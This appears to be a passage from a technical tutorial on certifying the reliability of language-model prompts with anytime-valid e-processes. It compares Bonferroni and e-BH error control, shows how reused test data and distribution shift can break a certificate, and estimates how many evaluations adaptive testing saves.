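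The fifth prompt reaches its threshold, so the engineers certify all five, although the first four miss theirs. A wealth of 40 for each of the five prompts is enough, whereas Bonferroni would require 200 for each. An implementer who follows the formula in Zecchin and colleagues' appendix literally would certify only the fifth prompt, because the formula checks each rank separately.

The proof that this controls the FDR is short. Suppose the rule certifies $R$ prompts. Each of them has a wealth of at least $200/R$, so for each of them $1/R \le W_j/200$. Every unreliable prompt in the set adds $1/R$ to the unreliable share of the set, so

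$$\text{unreliable share} \;\le\; \sum_{j \text{ unreliable}} \frac{W_j}{200}.$$

The expected wealth of an unreliable prompt is at most 1 at any stopping time. The expected share is therefore at most the number of unreliable prompts divided by 200, which can't exceed $20/200 = 0.1$. The terms don't need to be independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

Under e-BH, each certified prompt lowers the threshold for the next. The first prompt's e-value must reach 200, the second's only 100, and the third's 66.7. Suppose the engineers test greedily and five prompts answer every email correctly. Certifying them takes 45, 40, 36, 34 and 32 emails, or 187 in all, compared with 225 under Bonferroni. If the engineers knew in advance which five to test, they could test them all together and certify them with 32 emails each, or 160 in all. The thresholds can also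 fall under FWER control, but more slowly. Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni that Farzaneh and Simeone describe, lowers the threshold from 200 to 190 for the second prompt and to 180 for the third.

### How a certificate can disappear

A drawback of the e-BH rule is that one wrong answer from one prompt can cancel every certificate. If the engineers run the fifth prompt in the table on one more email and it gets the answer wrong, its wealth falls from 41 to 20.5. No rank then reaches its threshold, and all five prompts lose their certificates.

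Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, object to this because they think a researcher should never have to regret collecting more data. Using each prompt's highest wealth so far, as the Bonferroni version does, would meet their objection, but e-BH then loses its general FDR guarantee. In their counterexample, which uses two dependent e-processes for true null hypotheses, applying e-BH to the running maxima gives an FDR of about 1.08 times the permitted level.

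They also give a valid fix, which is to shrink the maximum before using it. One of their formulas replaces a maximum of $M$ with $\sqrt{M} - 1$. This is a large reduction, since a prompt's wealth would have to peak at 1,681 to count as 40.

Adaptive learn-then-test can avoid the problem without any drawback. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* that the certified set never shrinks if the engineers test only uncertified prompts. The certified prompts' wealths are then frozen, so those prompts still meet the threshold for a set of their size, and testing the others can only enlarge the set. The epsilon-greedy policy satisfies this condition because it makes both its greedy and its random choices from the uncertified prompts rather than from all 20.

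### Why any acquisition policy is safe

Farzaneh and Simeone's theorem allows the engineers to stop at any time $T$, which may depend on everything they have seen. If they use an FWER rule such as Bonferroni, the FWER is at most $\delta$, and if they use e-BH, the FDR is at most $\delta$. The theorem holds regardless of how good the acquisition policy is.

Skipping a prompt is the same as betting 0 on it, which the engineers were always allowed to do. An unreliable prompt's wealth doesn't rise on average in a round where they test it and doesn't change in a round where they skip it, so no method of choosing when to test it can make its wealth rise on average.

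Ville's inequality and the Bonferroni argument then apply as before. The e-BH proof above requires only that each unreliable prompt's expected wealth is at most 1 when the engineers stop.

A bad policy wastes time, but it doesn't produce false certificates more often than the error level allows. If the engineers use the whole budget on the three worst prompts, they will most likely end with an empty set. They may also choose by hunch, follow advice from another language model, or change policy halfway through.

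One restriction remains. The engineers must choose the prompt before they see how it does on the new email. Running all 20 prompts on every email and then counting it only for the prompts that got it right would be the same cheat as setting the bet after seeing the answer. (Running several prompts on the same email is fine if the engineers count every result. Later sections take up what sharing test cases does to the guarantee and to the cost.)

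### Where the idea came from

Zecchin and colleagues took this separation between choosing tests and judging evidence from work on bandit problems, which are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In these problems, a gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which arm to pull next. In bandit multiple testing, each arm has its own hypothesis, and the gambler wants to find as many good arms as possible without declaring too many bad ones good.

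Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, studied arms whose average reward may or may not be above a known baseline. They used p-values that remain valid under continuous monitoring and applied the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them after every pull. This already controlled false discoveries for any choice of arms, but it had a drawback.

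The price arises because adaptive sampling makes the p-values depend on one another. How many tests prompt 7 gets depends on how the other prompts have done, so when the engineers stop, the 20 p-values are linked even if the emails behind them are independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to hold the FDR at its nominal level when the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way, but not in general. To guarantee an FDR of $\delta$, Jamieson and Jain run the procedure at the stricter level

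$$\delta' = \frac{\delta}{6.4\,\log(36/\delta)},$$

which for $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0027. They suspected that most of this correction was an artefact of their proof. They recommended running the procedure at the uncorrected level, and did so in their own simulations.

Xu and colleagues found a sharper correction for p-values, and then showed that e-values don't need one. If the p-values are the reciprocals of e-values, the two procedures certify exactly the same prompts when run at the same level, so the only difference is the level that the proof permits. For 20 candidates and a guaranteed FDR of 0.1, it works out like this:

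| Method | Permitted level | Wealth needed to certify one prompt alone | Correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-values, Jamieson and Jain's correction | 0.0027 | about 7,500 | 76 |
| P-values, Xu and colleagues' correction | 0.028 | about 720 | 56 |
| E-values with e-BH | 0.1 | 200 | 45 |

(The last two columns assume the fixed bet of 0.625 and take the reciprocal of the wealth as the p-value.)

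Xu and colleagues divide a bandit algorithm into an exploration component, which picks the arms, and an evidence component, which keeps the e-processes and applies e-BH. The proof uses only the evidence component, so the guarantee also covers cases that Jamieson and Jain's argument didn't, such as pulling several arms at once, arms whose rewards are correlated, and several research groups pulling the same arms. For testers without a better idea, they suggest always pulling the undeclared arm with the largest e-process. Zecchin and colleagues' greedy rule adds the random draws to this rule.

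### Other ways to choose

Since any policy is safe, the engineers can look for a faster one. The greedy rule's weakness is that it ranks prompts by total wealth, which depends on how often a prompt has been tested as well as how good it is. Suppose prompt X has a wealth of 3 after 20 emails, and prompt Y has a wealth of 1.6 after answering all 4 of its emails correctly. A greedy tester picks X. But the logarithm of X's wealth has grown by 0.055 per email and that of Y's by 0.118, so Y looks quicker to certify, though the evidence is thin.

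For each uncertified prompt, Lin and colleagues draw a random number from a distribution centred on the prompt's average log-growth per test, then test the prompt with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for prompts with few tests and narrows as tests accumulate, so a prompt with 4 tests can draw a very high number and be tested again, while a prompt with mediocre results over 200 tests almost never does. In their simulations, this policy needs fewer samples than the greedy rule.

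Jamieson and Jain use an upper confidence bound instead. They add a margin of uncertainty to each uncertified arm's average reward and pull the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks with the number of pulls. An arm with few pulls has a wide margin, so they keep testing it until there is good reason to think it is poor.

This policy retests an unlucky prompt when its total, the measured accuracy plus the margin, becomes the highest, rather than at random. For example, with one of the margins from their paper, rescaled for scores between 0 and 1, and an error level of 0.1, prompt A has a measured accuracy of 0 and a margin of 1.23 after one wrong answer. If prompt B gets 85% of its emails right, its total falls below 1.23 after about two dozen tests, and A gets its second email. Under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 20 candidates, random exploration would take 80 rounds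 on average to pick A again.

Xu and colleagues also describe a policy built on best-arm identification, a well-studied bandit problem in which the goal is to find the arm with the highest average reward. The engineers would run a best-arm algorithm on the uncertified prompts until it selects one, test only that prompt until they can certify it, and then repeat the process with the rest. This suits engineers who want the most accurate prompts first. But if every remaining prompt is unreliable, they would keep testing the selected one until the budget runs out.

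The engineers may also have preferences unrelated to accuracy. If they plan to deploy the shortest certified prompt, they can test short prompts first and move to longer ones only when the results for the short ones are discouraging. A policy based only on wealth may reach $d$ certificates without adequately testing a short prompt.

### When to stop

The engineers can't wait to stop until every reliable prompt has its certificate, because they can never know that this has happened. Jamieson and Jain point out that a good arm may be better than the baseline by an arbitrarily small amount. No realistic number of emails will distinguish a prompt with a risk of 0.1999, which is reliable, from one with a risk of 0.2001, which isn't. Confidence bounds do let the engineers make a weaker statement, that any good arm they have missed is within some margin of the baseline. The margin shrinks as testing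 continues.

Adaptive learn-then-test stops once it has certified $d$ prompts, a number the engineers choose. Setting $d = 1$ requires the least testing but gives them only one prompt to deploy. A higher $d$ lets them pick the shortest of the certified prompts or the cheapest one to run. If $d$ exceeds the number of reliable prompts, testing will almost certainly continue to the limit $t_{\max}$ and return fewer than $d$ prompts, but the guarantee will still hold.

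With $d = 1$ and a greedy policy, FDR control saves little over Bonferroni. Its lower thresholds apply only when several prompts have substantial wealth at the same time, and a greedy policy tends to raise one prompt's wealth to 200 while the others are still near 1.

The proof does not depend on $d$, and the theorem covers any stopping time, so the engineers can lower $d$ when money runs short, raise it if the first certified prompts are too long, or use a different stopping rule. Xu and colleagues describe a procedure that stops when too many rounds have passed since the last certificate, for a setting where every test case yields a result for every arm. Engineers who test one prompt per round would have to allow a long gap, because even a prompt that makes no mistakes needs 45 emails to go from a wealth of 1 to the first certificate.

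## What the certificate promises and what can break it

The theorem behind adaptive learn-then-test limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong over many runs. It does not give the probability that the set of certified prompts from a particular run contains a bad prompt.

The difference matters most when the candidates are poor. Suppose a company tests a new batch of 20 prompts every week at an error level of 0.1, and all the prompts are unreliable. The guarantee still allows up to one batch in ten to produce a certificate, and every one of those certificates is wrong.

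### Two definitions of the false discovery rate

Zecchin and colleagues leave runs that certify nothing out of their FDR, so for the weekly batches it is 1. The e-BH rule controls the standard FDR, which Farzaneh and Simeone use and which counts those runs as zero. The two are related by

$$\text{share among non-empty runs} = \frac{\text{standard FDR}}{P(\text{the run certifies something})}.$$

An FDR of 0.1 limits the average share of false certifications, among runs that certify something, to 0.11 if 90% of runs do so, but only to 0.4 if 25% do. The definition that Zecchin and colleagues give is therefore stronger than what their procedure guarantees. They also write that FWER control automatically gives FDR control, which is true of the standard definition but not of theirs. The weekly batches, for example, have an FWER of at most 0.1, but their average share of false certifications among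 non-empty runs is 1.

The printed definition is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know, since nobody deploys a prompt from an empty set.

### Picking one prompt after FDR control

If every run certifies ten prompts and exactly one of them is bad, the FDR is 10%. But if the bad prompt is always the shortest, engineers who always deploy the shortest certified prompt will deploy a bad one every time.

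That example follows from the definition of the FDR, but the e-BH rule could not produce it. Its lowest possible threshold for 20 candidates is $200/20 = 10$, and any given unreliable prompt reaches a wealth of 10 with probability at most 0.1. The rule can still often certify a bad prompt that is shorter than every good one. Suppose ten prompts are good and the other ten are shorter, with risks just above the limit. The engineers have asked for 15 certificates, so after certifying the ten good prompts they use the rest of a large testing budget on the bad ones. The next prompt needs a wealth of only $200/11$, or about 18, and each bad prompt has roughly a 5% chance of reaching it. With independent tests, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, and then the shortest certified prompt is a bad one. The FDR is still at most 5%.

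With Bonferroni, each bad prompt would need a wealth of 200, and the chance of deploying one would be at most 5%.

Drawing the prompt at random from the certified set is safe under FDR control, because the chance of drawing a bad one equals the FDR. The engineers could also protect a deliberate choice by lowering the error level. If the set never holds more than ten prompts, any bad member makes up at least a tenth of it, so an FDR of 0.01 keeps the chance of any bad member to at most 0.1. But at that level, e-BH requires a wealth of 200 from each prompt if it certifies ten, and more if it certifies fewer. Bonferroni requires 200 whatever the size of the set, so the engineers would do better to use it from the start.

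Zecchin and colleagues pick single configurations under both criteria. In their prompt experiment, they take the shortest certified prompt. In a wireless experiment, the candidates are 75 base station configurations, which combine three scheduling rules with 25 power levels. A reliable configuration must keep queues short and energy efficiency high for high-priority users. The evidence for each configuration is the smaller of two wealths, one per requirement. This is valid because a configuration that fails either requirement has at least one wealth that isn't expected to grow. From the certified set, they choose the configuration with the lowest energy-delay product for the other users.

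They report that the configurations picked after FDR control were unreliable significantly less than 10% of the time, so the weaker guarantee did no harm there. This check is somewhat informative because the energy-delay product of the chosen configuration fell as they loosened the queue limit. The secondary goal therefore favored configurations near the limit, where unreliable ones are most likely to be certified by mistake. Choosing the shortest prompt similarly favors prompts near the accuracy requirement, since the shortest certified prompt got longer as they raised that requirement, but they don't report how often the chosen prompts were unreliable.

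### Losses between 0 and 1

The wealth formula needs a cap on the loss. Suppose the engineers bet 0.625 and score a disastrous answer as a loss of 5. That answer multiplies the wealth by $1 + 0.625 \times (0.2 - 5) = -2$. A second such answer multiplies it by $-2$ again, so two in a row quadruple the wealth.

Right-or-wrong scores can't cause this problem, but delays and costs can. The usual remedy is to clip the loss and rescale it. In a scheduling example, Farzaneh and Simeone treat any average delay above 20 milliseconds as 20 and divide by 20, so a limit of 10 milliseconds becomes a risk limit of 0.5. The certificate then covers only the clipped delay. If a scheduler has a delay of 5 milliseconds in 95% of episodes and 200 milliseconds in the rest, its clipped average is 5.75 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but its real average is 14.75 milliseconds, which is above it.

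Raising the cap to 200 milliseconds would bring those episodes into the test, but the same 10-millisecond limit would become a risk limit of 0.05, and a single episode at the cap could cancel the gains from many good ones.

### New test cases every time

Step 2 of the betting proof requires the expected loss on the next email, given everything the engineers have seen, to equal the prompt's true risk. Farzaneh and Simeone meet this condition by drawing each round's data independently of the earlier rounds. Using a file of stored emails can break it in several ways.

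The crudest way to break the certificate is to go through the same file more than once. Suppose a prompt with a true risk of 0.22 happens to get only 14 of 100 stored emails wrong. With a bet of 0.625, its wealth after one pass is about 1.5, which is almost no evidence. If the model gives the same answers every time, each further pass multiplies the wealth by the same factor. The wealth exceeds 200 by the end of the thirteenth pass, after 1,300 evaluations of only 100 distinct emails.

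The order of the emails matters too. If the first 45 in the file are easy, a prompt that handles only easy emails can be certified before it is tested on a hard one. Shuffling the file beforehand fixes this. Emails from the same customer thread belong together as one test case with an averaged loss, since a prompt that misreads the first is likely to misread the rest.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mistake in model rankings. Some sequential methods treat the items of a fixed benchmark as independent draws from one distribution. In the paper's simulations, such a method could certify that one model was better on average when the two were nearly equal overall but each was stronger on different items. The paper's method runs the whole benchmark repeatedly and certifies differences on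 that benchmark, not on unseen items. Repeated passes are valid for that purpose because the only uncertainty is how the models' answers vary from run to run.

Different random seeds don't make runs independent if the runs share a cache or some other state on the provider's side. Nobody can detect this dependence from the table of scores, so the engineers have to know how they collected the data.

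### When one prompt's results foretell another's

A subtler problem arises when several prompts use the same stored emails at different times. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) illustrates it with two streams of coin tosses, where the second is a copy of the first running one toss ahead. A gambler bets half of the current wealth on heads in the first stream, so heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. After one toss, the gambler looks at the second stream, bets again if the next toss will be heads, and quits otherwise.

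| First toss | Second toss | Gambler's choice | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Plays on | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | Quits | 1.50 |
| Tails | Heads | Plays on | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | Quits | 0.50 |

The average wealth over the four equally likely cases is 1.25, but a valid e-value would average at most 1 because the coin is fair. The gambler's wealth is a local e-process but not a global one. A local e-process is valid when the decision to stop depends only on its own stream, while a global e-process remains valid when the decision uses everything the tester has seen. Adaptive learn-then-test uses the results of all the prompts to decide when to stop, so it needs global e-processes for the e-BH rule. Xu et al. and Tavyrikov et al. both assume global e-processes.

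Wang and colleagues prove that local e-processes of the kind used here are global if the data meet a causal condition. Results within a round may depend on one another in any way, but given the round's covariates (background facts known before the results), they must be independent of all earlier rounds. So 20 prompts may share an email if they are all tested on it in the same round.

Wang and colleagues' condition lets the tester look at the next covariate before deciding whether to stop. Engineers certifying prompts can't rely on it to read the next email first, because Wang and colleagues' null hypotheses hold for every value of the covariate, whereas an unreliable prompt only has to be bad on average. An engineer who previewed the emails and tested a prompt only on the short ones might certify a prompt that fails on long ones.

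### Item 17

Suppose the engineers have a file of stored emails, and prompt A gets item 17 in round 3 while prompt B gets it in round 9. Item 17 quotes two order numbers, and A picks the wrong one. B will probably do the same. So by round 9, B's expected loss on its next item, given what the engineers already know, no longer equals B's true risk.

To see how much this can matter, take an extreme case in which A and B always fail on the same emails and both have a risk just above 0.2. The engineers run A through the file until its first error, then run B in the same order and stop just before that email. With a bet of 0.625, B's wealth is $1.125^k$ if A answered $k$ emails correctly before its first error. At a risk of 0.2, the average is

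$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.2 \times 0.8^k \times 1.125^k = 0.2 \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.9} = 2.$$

The proof of the e-BH guarantee requires an average of at most 1, so it fails.

The Bonferroni correction still holds if the engineers fixed B's order of emails before they saw any results and set B's bets using only B's own past results. B's answers to that list then determine its whole wealth path, and the engineers decide only how far along it to go. To certify B, the path must reach 200 somewhere. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever does is at most 0.005 if B is unreliable, even if the engineers know where the path peaks. Summing this bound over the 20 prompts gives an FWER of at most 0.1, as before.

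Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the engineers skip every email that A got wrong and give B the next one instead. B then never makes an error, and they certify it after 45 tests even though its risk is above the limit. Betting 0 on those emails has the same effect. The aGRAPA and online Newton strategies set each prompt's bet from that prompt's own losses, so they meet the condition on bets.

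| How the prompts use the stored emails | Bonferroni on the highest wealth | e-BH on the current wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Each email serves one round only, for the prompts chosen beforehand | Valid | Valid |
| Each prompt follows its own fixed order, in different rounds | Valid, if each prompt's bets use only its own results | Guarantee lost |
| Engineers choose a prompt's emails using other prompts' results on them | Invalid | Invalid |

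For the middle row, Wang and colleagues point out that e-BH amounts to the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on p-values that may depend on one another. In the worst case, the FDR can then be up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$ times the nominal level. For 20 prompts the factor is about 3.6, so the engineers can be sure only that the FDR is below 0.36. Wang and colleagues show that the stopped wealth may not be an e-value, but they give no example where the FDR gets that high.

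The engineers could divide the error level by 3.6 to restore their 0.1 guarantee. If only one prompt were certified, it would then need a wealth of about 720, the same as with the corrected p-values of Xu and colleagues. The engineers could instead reuse the formula $\sqrt{M} - 1$, which repairs e-BH when it uses the highest wealth so far, $M$. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) shows that such functions, called adjusters, also keep the evidence valid whatever other information the tester uses. But with this formula, the same prompt would need a peak wealth of 40,401, or 91 correct answers in a row.

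For 20 candidates, then, dividing the error level requires much less evidence than using this adjuster. Even so, dividing gives a threshold below Bonferroni's 200 only when the set holds at least four prompts. Bonferroni is the better choice for engineers who expect fewer, because it needs no repair and lets them choose freely from the set.

If they need FDR control, the cleanest solution is to use each email in only one round. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) takes this approach to finding the best models. Each round uses a new question, and the tester chooses which models will answer it before seeing any scores on it. A model may skip several questions and return later, but it then answers only new ones.

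Slow graders can recreate the problem even with this design. If A's score on item 17 comes back today and B's next week, the engineers could stop in between, knowing what B's score is likely to be. They should count a round only when all its scores are in, and should not decide to stop before then.

### Prompts written during the run

Suppose an engineer reads the errors halfway through testing and writes a better prompt. The new prompt starts with a wealth of 1, and its test can use only emails drawn after it was written, because it may be tuned to the earlier ones. It also needs a share of the error level. If the 20 original prompts have used all of it, adding a 21st can push the FWER above 0.1.

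The engineers can reserve part of the allowed error probability at the start for prompts added later. If they split 0.08 among the original prompts, each gets 0.004, which raises the wealth it needs from 200 to 250 and the number of consecutive correct answers from 45 to 47. The first added prompt gets half of the remaining 0.02, and each later one gets half of what is left, so the reserve never runs out. The first four added prompts have thresholds of 100, 200, 400 and 800, and each doubling requires about six more correct answers. Given everything observed before it was written, a new prompt's wealth follows the same betting rules as any other prompt's, so the chance of a wrong certificate is at most its share.

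Under e-BH, the engineers can plan for a larger candidate set, say 25, and leave five places empty. The thresholds then become $250/i$. Wang and colleagues also allow them to multiply each wealth by a weight fixed in advance, if the weights add up to no more than the number of candidates. The engineers could give each of the 20 original prompts a weight of 1.15 and each of the five reserved places a weight of 0.4, which add up to 25. To be certified alone, an original prompt would then need a wealth of 217 and a reserved one 625. Tavyrikov and colleagues credit Xu and Ramdas (2023) with a "doubly sequential" framework for the more general case, in which both hypotheses and data keep arriving.

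The weekly batches from the start of this section pose the same problem on a larger scale. If the company wants at most a 10% chance of ever deploying a bad prompt, it has to split that 10% across all its batches.

### When deployment differs from the test

Suppose 20% of the test emails are hard, and a prompt gets 35% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones wrong. Its risk is 0.11, well below the limit. If a product recall raises the share of hard emails to 60%, its risk rises to 0.23. The certificate was correct for the original mixture of emails, but it doesn't cover the new one.

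*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which the calibration and test questions differ in difficulty. The models may decline to answer when a confidence score is too low, and the risk limit is 0.1. With a threshold calibrated on easy questions, a Qwen model had a risk of 0.233 on questions that a separate reference model found hard. With a threshold calibrated on hard questions, the models answered none of the easy ones, although a threshold calibrated on easy questions would have let them answer all of these with a risk of 0.008.

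If the engineers know how the mixture will change, they can reweight the test losses. In the recall example, hard emails are three times as common in deployment as in the test and easy ones are half as common, so a hard email's loss is multiplied by 3 and an easy one's by 0.5. The average weighted loss is 0.23, which is the risk in deployment. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this kind of weighting for a related family of methods and notes that large weights may require larger samples. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the weighting to continuous monitoring when the weights are known, and notes that weighted losses may be unbounded.

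This brings back the problem of the cap for the betting method. A weighted loss can now be as high as 3, so the largest safe bet falls from 1.25 to $1/(3 - 0.2)$, or about 0.36. If deployment includes a type of email that is absent from the test data, weighting cannot correct for it. Both Zecchin and colleagues and Farzaneh and Simeone leave distribution shift to future work.

The mail may also change during testing. The betting argument then refutes only the null hypothesis that the risk was above the limit in every round. A wealth of 200 is evidence that the risk was acceptable during at least part of the run, which may have been the easy month at the beginning. The certificate also may not hold after the provider updates the language model, because it covers the prompt and the old model together.

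After deployment, the engineers can monitor the error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's running risk, averaged over all rounds since deployment, has risen too far above its nominal value. This average can be slow to reflect a change. If a prompt has a risk of 0.1 on its first 10,000 emails and 0.4 after that, its running risk reaches 0.2 only after another 5,000 emails.

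An alarm is more useful if a fallback is ready. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system in which a language model may abstain from uncertain decisions, uses learn-then-test to certify one threshold on ordinary data and another on data chosen to imitate a shift. After an alarm, it uses the stricter of the two, so a detected shift can only make it more cautious. The fallback's guarantee still holds only if the real shift resembles the imitated one. The email engineers could similarly certify a second prompt in advance on deliberately difficult mail, with its own share of the error level.

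## Where the savings come from and when they vanish

Adaptive testing saves evaluations by letting the engineers stop testing a prompt once it has its certificate, drop prompts that do badly, and end the whole run once they have enough certificates.

Take 20 prompts, of which 12 have a true risk of 0.1 and 8 have a true risk of 0.3. In a fixed design with Bonferroni, the engineers run each prompt on 200 emails, which gives each of the 12 good ones about a 90% chance of passing. If they instead bet 0.625 on every email and add the three savings one at a time, the expected cost falls roughly like this:

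| What the engineers do | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Run every prompt on 200 emails | 4,000 |
| Stop testing a prompt once its wealth reaches 200 | 3,200 |
| Also drop a prompt once its wealth falls to 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Also test one prompt at a time and end the run at the first certificate | 155 |

Betting certifies a good prompt within 200 emails only about 80% of the time, so the saving in the second row comes with a chance of missing a good prompt. In the third row, the engineers mistakenly drop a prompt with a true risk of 0.1 if its wealth falls to 0.1, which happens in fewer than one run in ten.

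Dropping the bad prompts saves the most evaluations in this example, about 1,600. Needing only one certificate then cuts the remaining evaluations by about nine tenths. Engineers who wanted all 12 would need the number of evaluations in the third row.

### The price of one certificate

The cost of certifying a single prompt follows from the betting game. With a good constant bet, the logarithm of the wealth grows by the same amount per email on average, so the number of emails is roughly the distance to the threshold divided by the growth per email:

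$$\text{expected tests} \approx \frac{\log(1/\text{level})}{\text{best growth rate of log-wealth}}.$$

Under Bonferroni the level for each prompt is $0.1/20 = 0.005$, and $\log 200$ is about 5.3. If the loss is 0 or 1, the best growth rate at a true risk $r$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $r$ and the limit, a standard measure of how quickly data tell two distributions apart. It is the function $h(r,\alpha)$ from the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. At a risk of 0.1 and a limit of 0.2 it is 0.0367, and $5.3/0.0367$ is about 144. The next table compares the formula with a fixed binomial test at the same level, whose sizes come from the normal approximation:

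| True risk | Betting, average tests | Fixed test, 80% power | Fixed test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 66 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 144 | 165 | 200 |
| 0.15 | 632 | 710 | 890 |
| 0.18 | 4,130 | 4,580 | 5,800 |

Early stopping alone saves, on average, a little over a quarter of the emails needed by a fixed test that has 90% power and was planned for exactly the right risk. Individual runs vary widely in length. At a true risk of 0.1, half finish by about email 126, but one in ten needs around 250.

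Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that the formula for this average is a lower bound for every test that keeps its error level and is certain to certify a reliable prompt eventually. Each email supplies, on average, 0.0367 units of evidence for a risk of 0.1 over a risk of 0.2. A test that always certifies a prompt with risk 0.1, and certifies one with risk 0.2 at most once in 200 runs, has to collect at least $\log 200$ units on average. The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution.

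The 0–1 loss requires more data than a constant loss. If a grader gave every answer from a prompt a loss of exactly 0.1, the risk would be the same, but the engineers could safely bet the maximum. Their wealth would grow by 12.5% with every email and reach 200 after 45 emails instead of 144.

The figure of 144 also depends on the engineers betting the ideal amount. For losses between 0 and 1, Agrawal and colleagues analyse a test that does not require this. After $n$ emails, it takes the log-wealth that the best constant bet would have earned so far and subtracts $\log(1+n) + 1$. The subtraction is large enough to keep the test valid even though the bet is chosen in hindsight. For a prompt with a risk of 0.1, the test takes a little over 300 emails, more than the 200 that a fixed test needs for 90% power. The subtraction matters less as the error level shrinks, and the test attains the lower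 bound as the level approaches zero. At a level of 0.005, the subtraction still accounts for more than half the log-wealth the test needs.

Splitting the initial wealth between a few bets takes less extra data if one of them is about right. With bets of 0.625 and 0.3125, the split adds at most about 19 emails to the test of a prompt with a risk of 0.1.

### The price of finding a good prompt

A good prompt needs about 144 emails to pass, but the engineers don't know in advance which prompt is good. If one prompt has a true risk of 0.1 and the other 19 are unreliable, uniform testing (running all 20 side by side until the good one passes) takes about $20 \times 144 = 2{,}880$ evaluations.

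Now let the engineers take the prompts in random order and drop each one when its wealth falls to 0.1. On average they meet half of the 19 bad prompts before the good one. The cost of dismissing a bad prompt depends on how bad it is:

| Risk of the 19 bad prompts | Tests to drop one | Evaluations until the first certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 340 |
| Just above 0.2 | 60 | 700 |

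(Having to return to a good prompt that they dropped too early adds up to about a tenth to these averages.)

If ten of the 20 prompts are good, the engineers test only about one bad prompt before reaching a good one. If the bad prompts have a risk of 0.3, the total is about 165 examples, little more than the 144 needed for the certificate itself.

A larger candidate set can lengthen exploration much more than certification. Going from 20 candidates to 200 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 200 to 2,000, which adds $\log 10 / 0.0367$, or about 63 tests, to each certificate at a risk of 0.1. But if there is still only one good prompt and the rest have a risk of 0.3, the engineers have to dismiss about 100 bad ones on average instead of about ten, and exploration goes from 200 tests to about 2,100.

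What counts is the share of good candidates and not how many candidates there are. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, show that finding $k$ of the $m$ good arms among $n$ takes about

$$\frac{k\,n}{m\,\Delta^2}$$

samples, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the good arms and the baseline. Their lower bound is for arms with normally distributed rewards, and the formula describes the case where all good arms are equally good and all the others sit exactly at the baseline.

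Nobody knows $m$ in advance, so their algorithm draws a small random subset of the arms, then a subset twice as large, and so on, and alternates among them. A larger subset can reduce the number of tests needed even when a small one already contains a good arm, since it may contain one that is easier to confirm. With the email prompts, certifying a prompt with a risk of 0.15 takes 632 tests and one with a risk of 0.05 takes 56. An engineer who has found the first could run more than 500 tests looking for the second and still finish in fewer tests than certifying the first would take.

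The engineers can ignore most of the candidate prompts because their risk limit is fixed. To prove that a prompt was within some margin of the best one, they would have had to test every prompt, because any untested one might be much better. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson illustrate how much testing this can take with 9,061 captions from a *New Yorker* contest, which readers had voted funny or not. A standard best-arm algorithm needed several million simulated votes to certify that a caption was within 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

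### What a careful fixed test could save

Comparing 340 evaluations with 2,880 flatters adaptive learn-then-test, because most of that saving doesn't need e-values.

Suppose the engineers use ordinary p-values, plan 200 emails for each prompt, and test the prompts one at a time. They can drop a prompt whenever it looks hopeless and stop the whole run when a prompt passes. The Bonferroni argument still applies, because each bad prompt has at most a 0.005 chance of passing on its planned 200 emails, whether or not the engineers run all of them. With 19 bad prompts at a risk of 0.3, this takes about 400 evaluations, compared with 340 for betting, and certifies the good prompt about 90% of the time.

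Betting has a greater advantage when the engineers plan for the wrong risk. If the good prompt has a risk of 0.05, the fixed test still uses all 200 emails, while betting 0.625 takes about 69. If its risk is 0.15, the fixed test passes it only about 19% of the time, and the engineers can't turn a narrow failure into a pass by labelling more emails. Betting lets them continue, but they will need a smaller bet than 0.625 and more than 600 emails.

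### Labels, evaluations and rounds

The number of labels needed depends on the kind of output being scored. If the prompts produce an order number, one answer key is enough to score all 20 of them. But if they produce a written reply to the customer, somebody has to judge each reply separately, so every evaluation needs its own label.

With one good prompt at a risk of 0.1 and 19 bad ones at 0.3, the schedules compare as follows:

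| Schedule | Rounds | Evaluations | Labels if each output needs its own judgement | Labels if one answer key scores every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 prompts on every email | 144 | 2,880 | 2,880 | 144 |
| One prompt at a time, each starting from the top of the same file | 340 | 340 | 340 | 144 |
| One prompt at a time, a new email every round | 340 | 340 | 340 | 340 |

If each output must be judged separately, adaptive testing saves the engineers about 2,500 judgements. If one set of labelled emails can be used to score every prompt, it saves model runs but no labels, because the good prompt needs about 144 labelled emails under any schedule and the bad prompts can be tested on the same ones.

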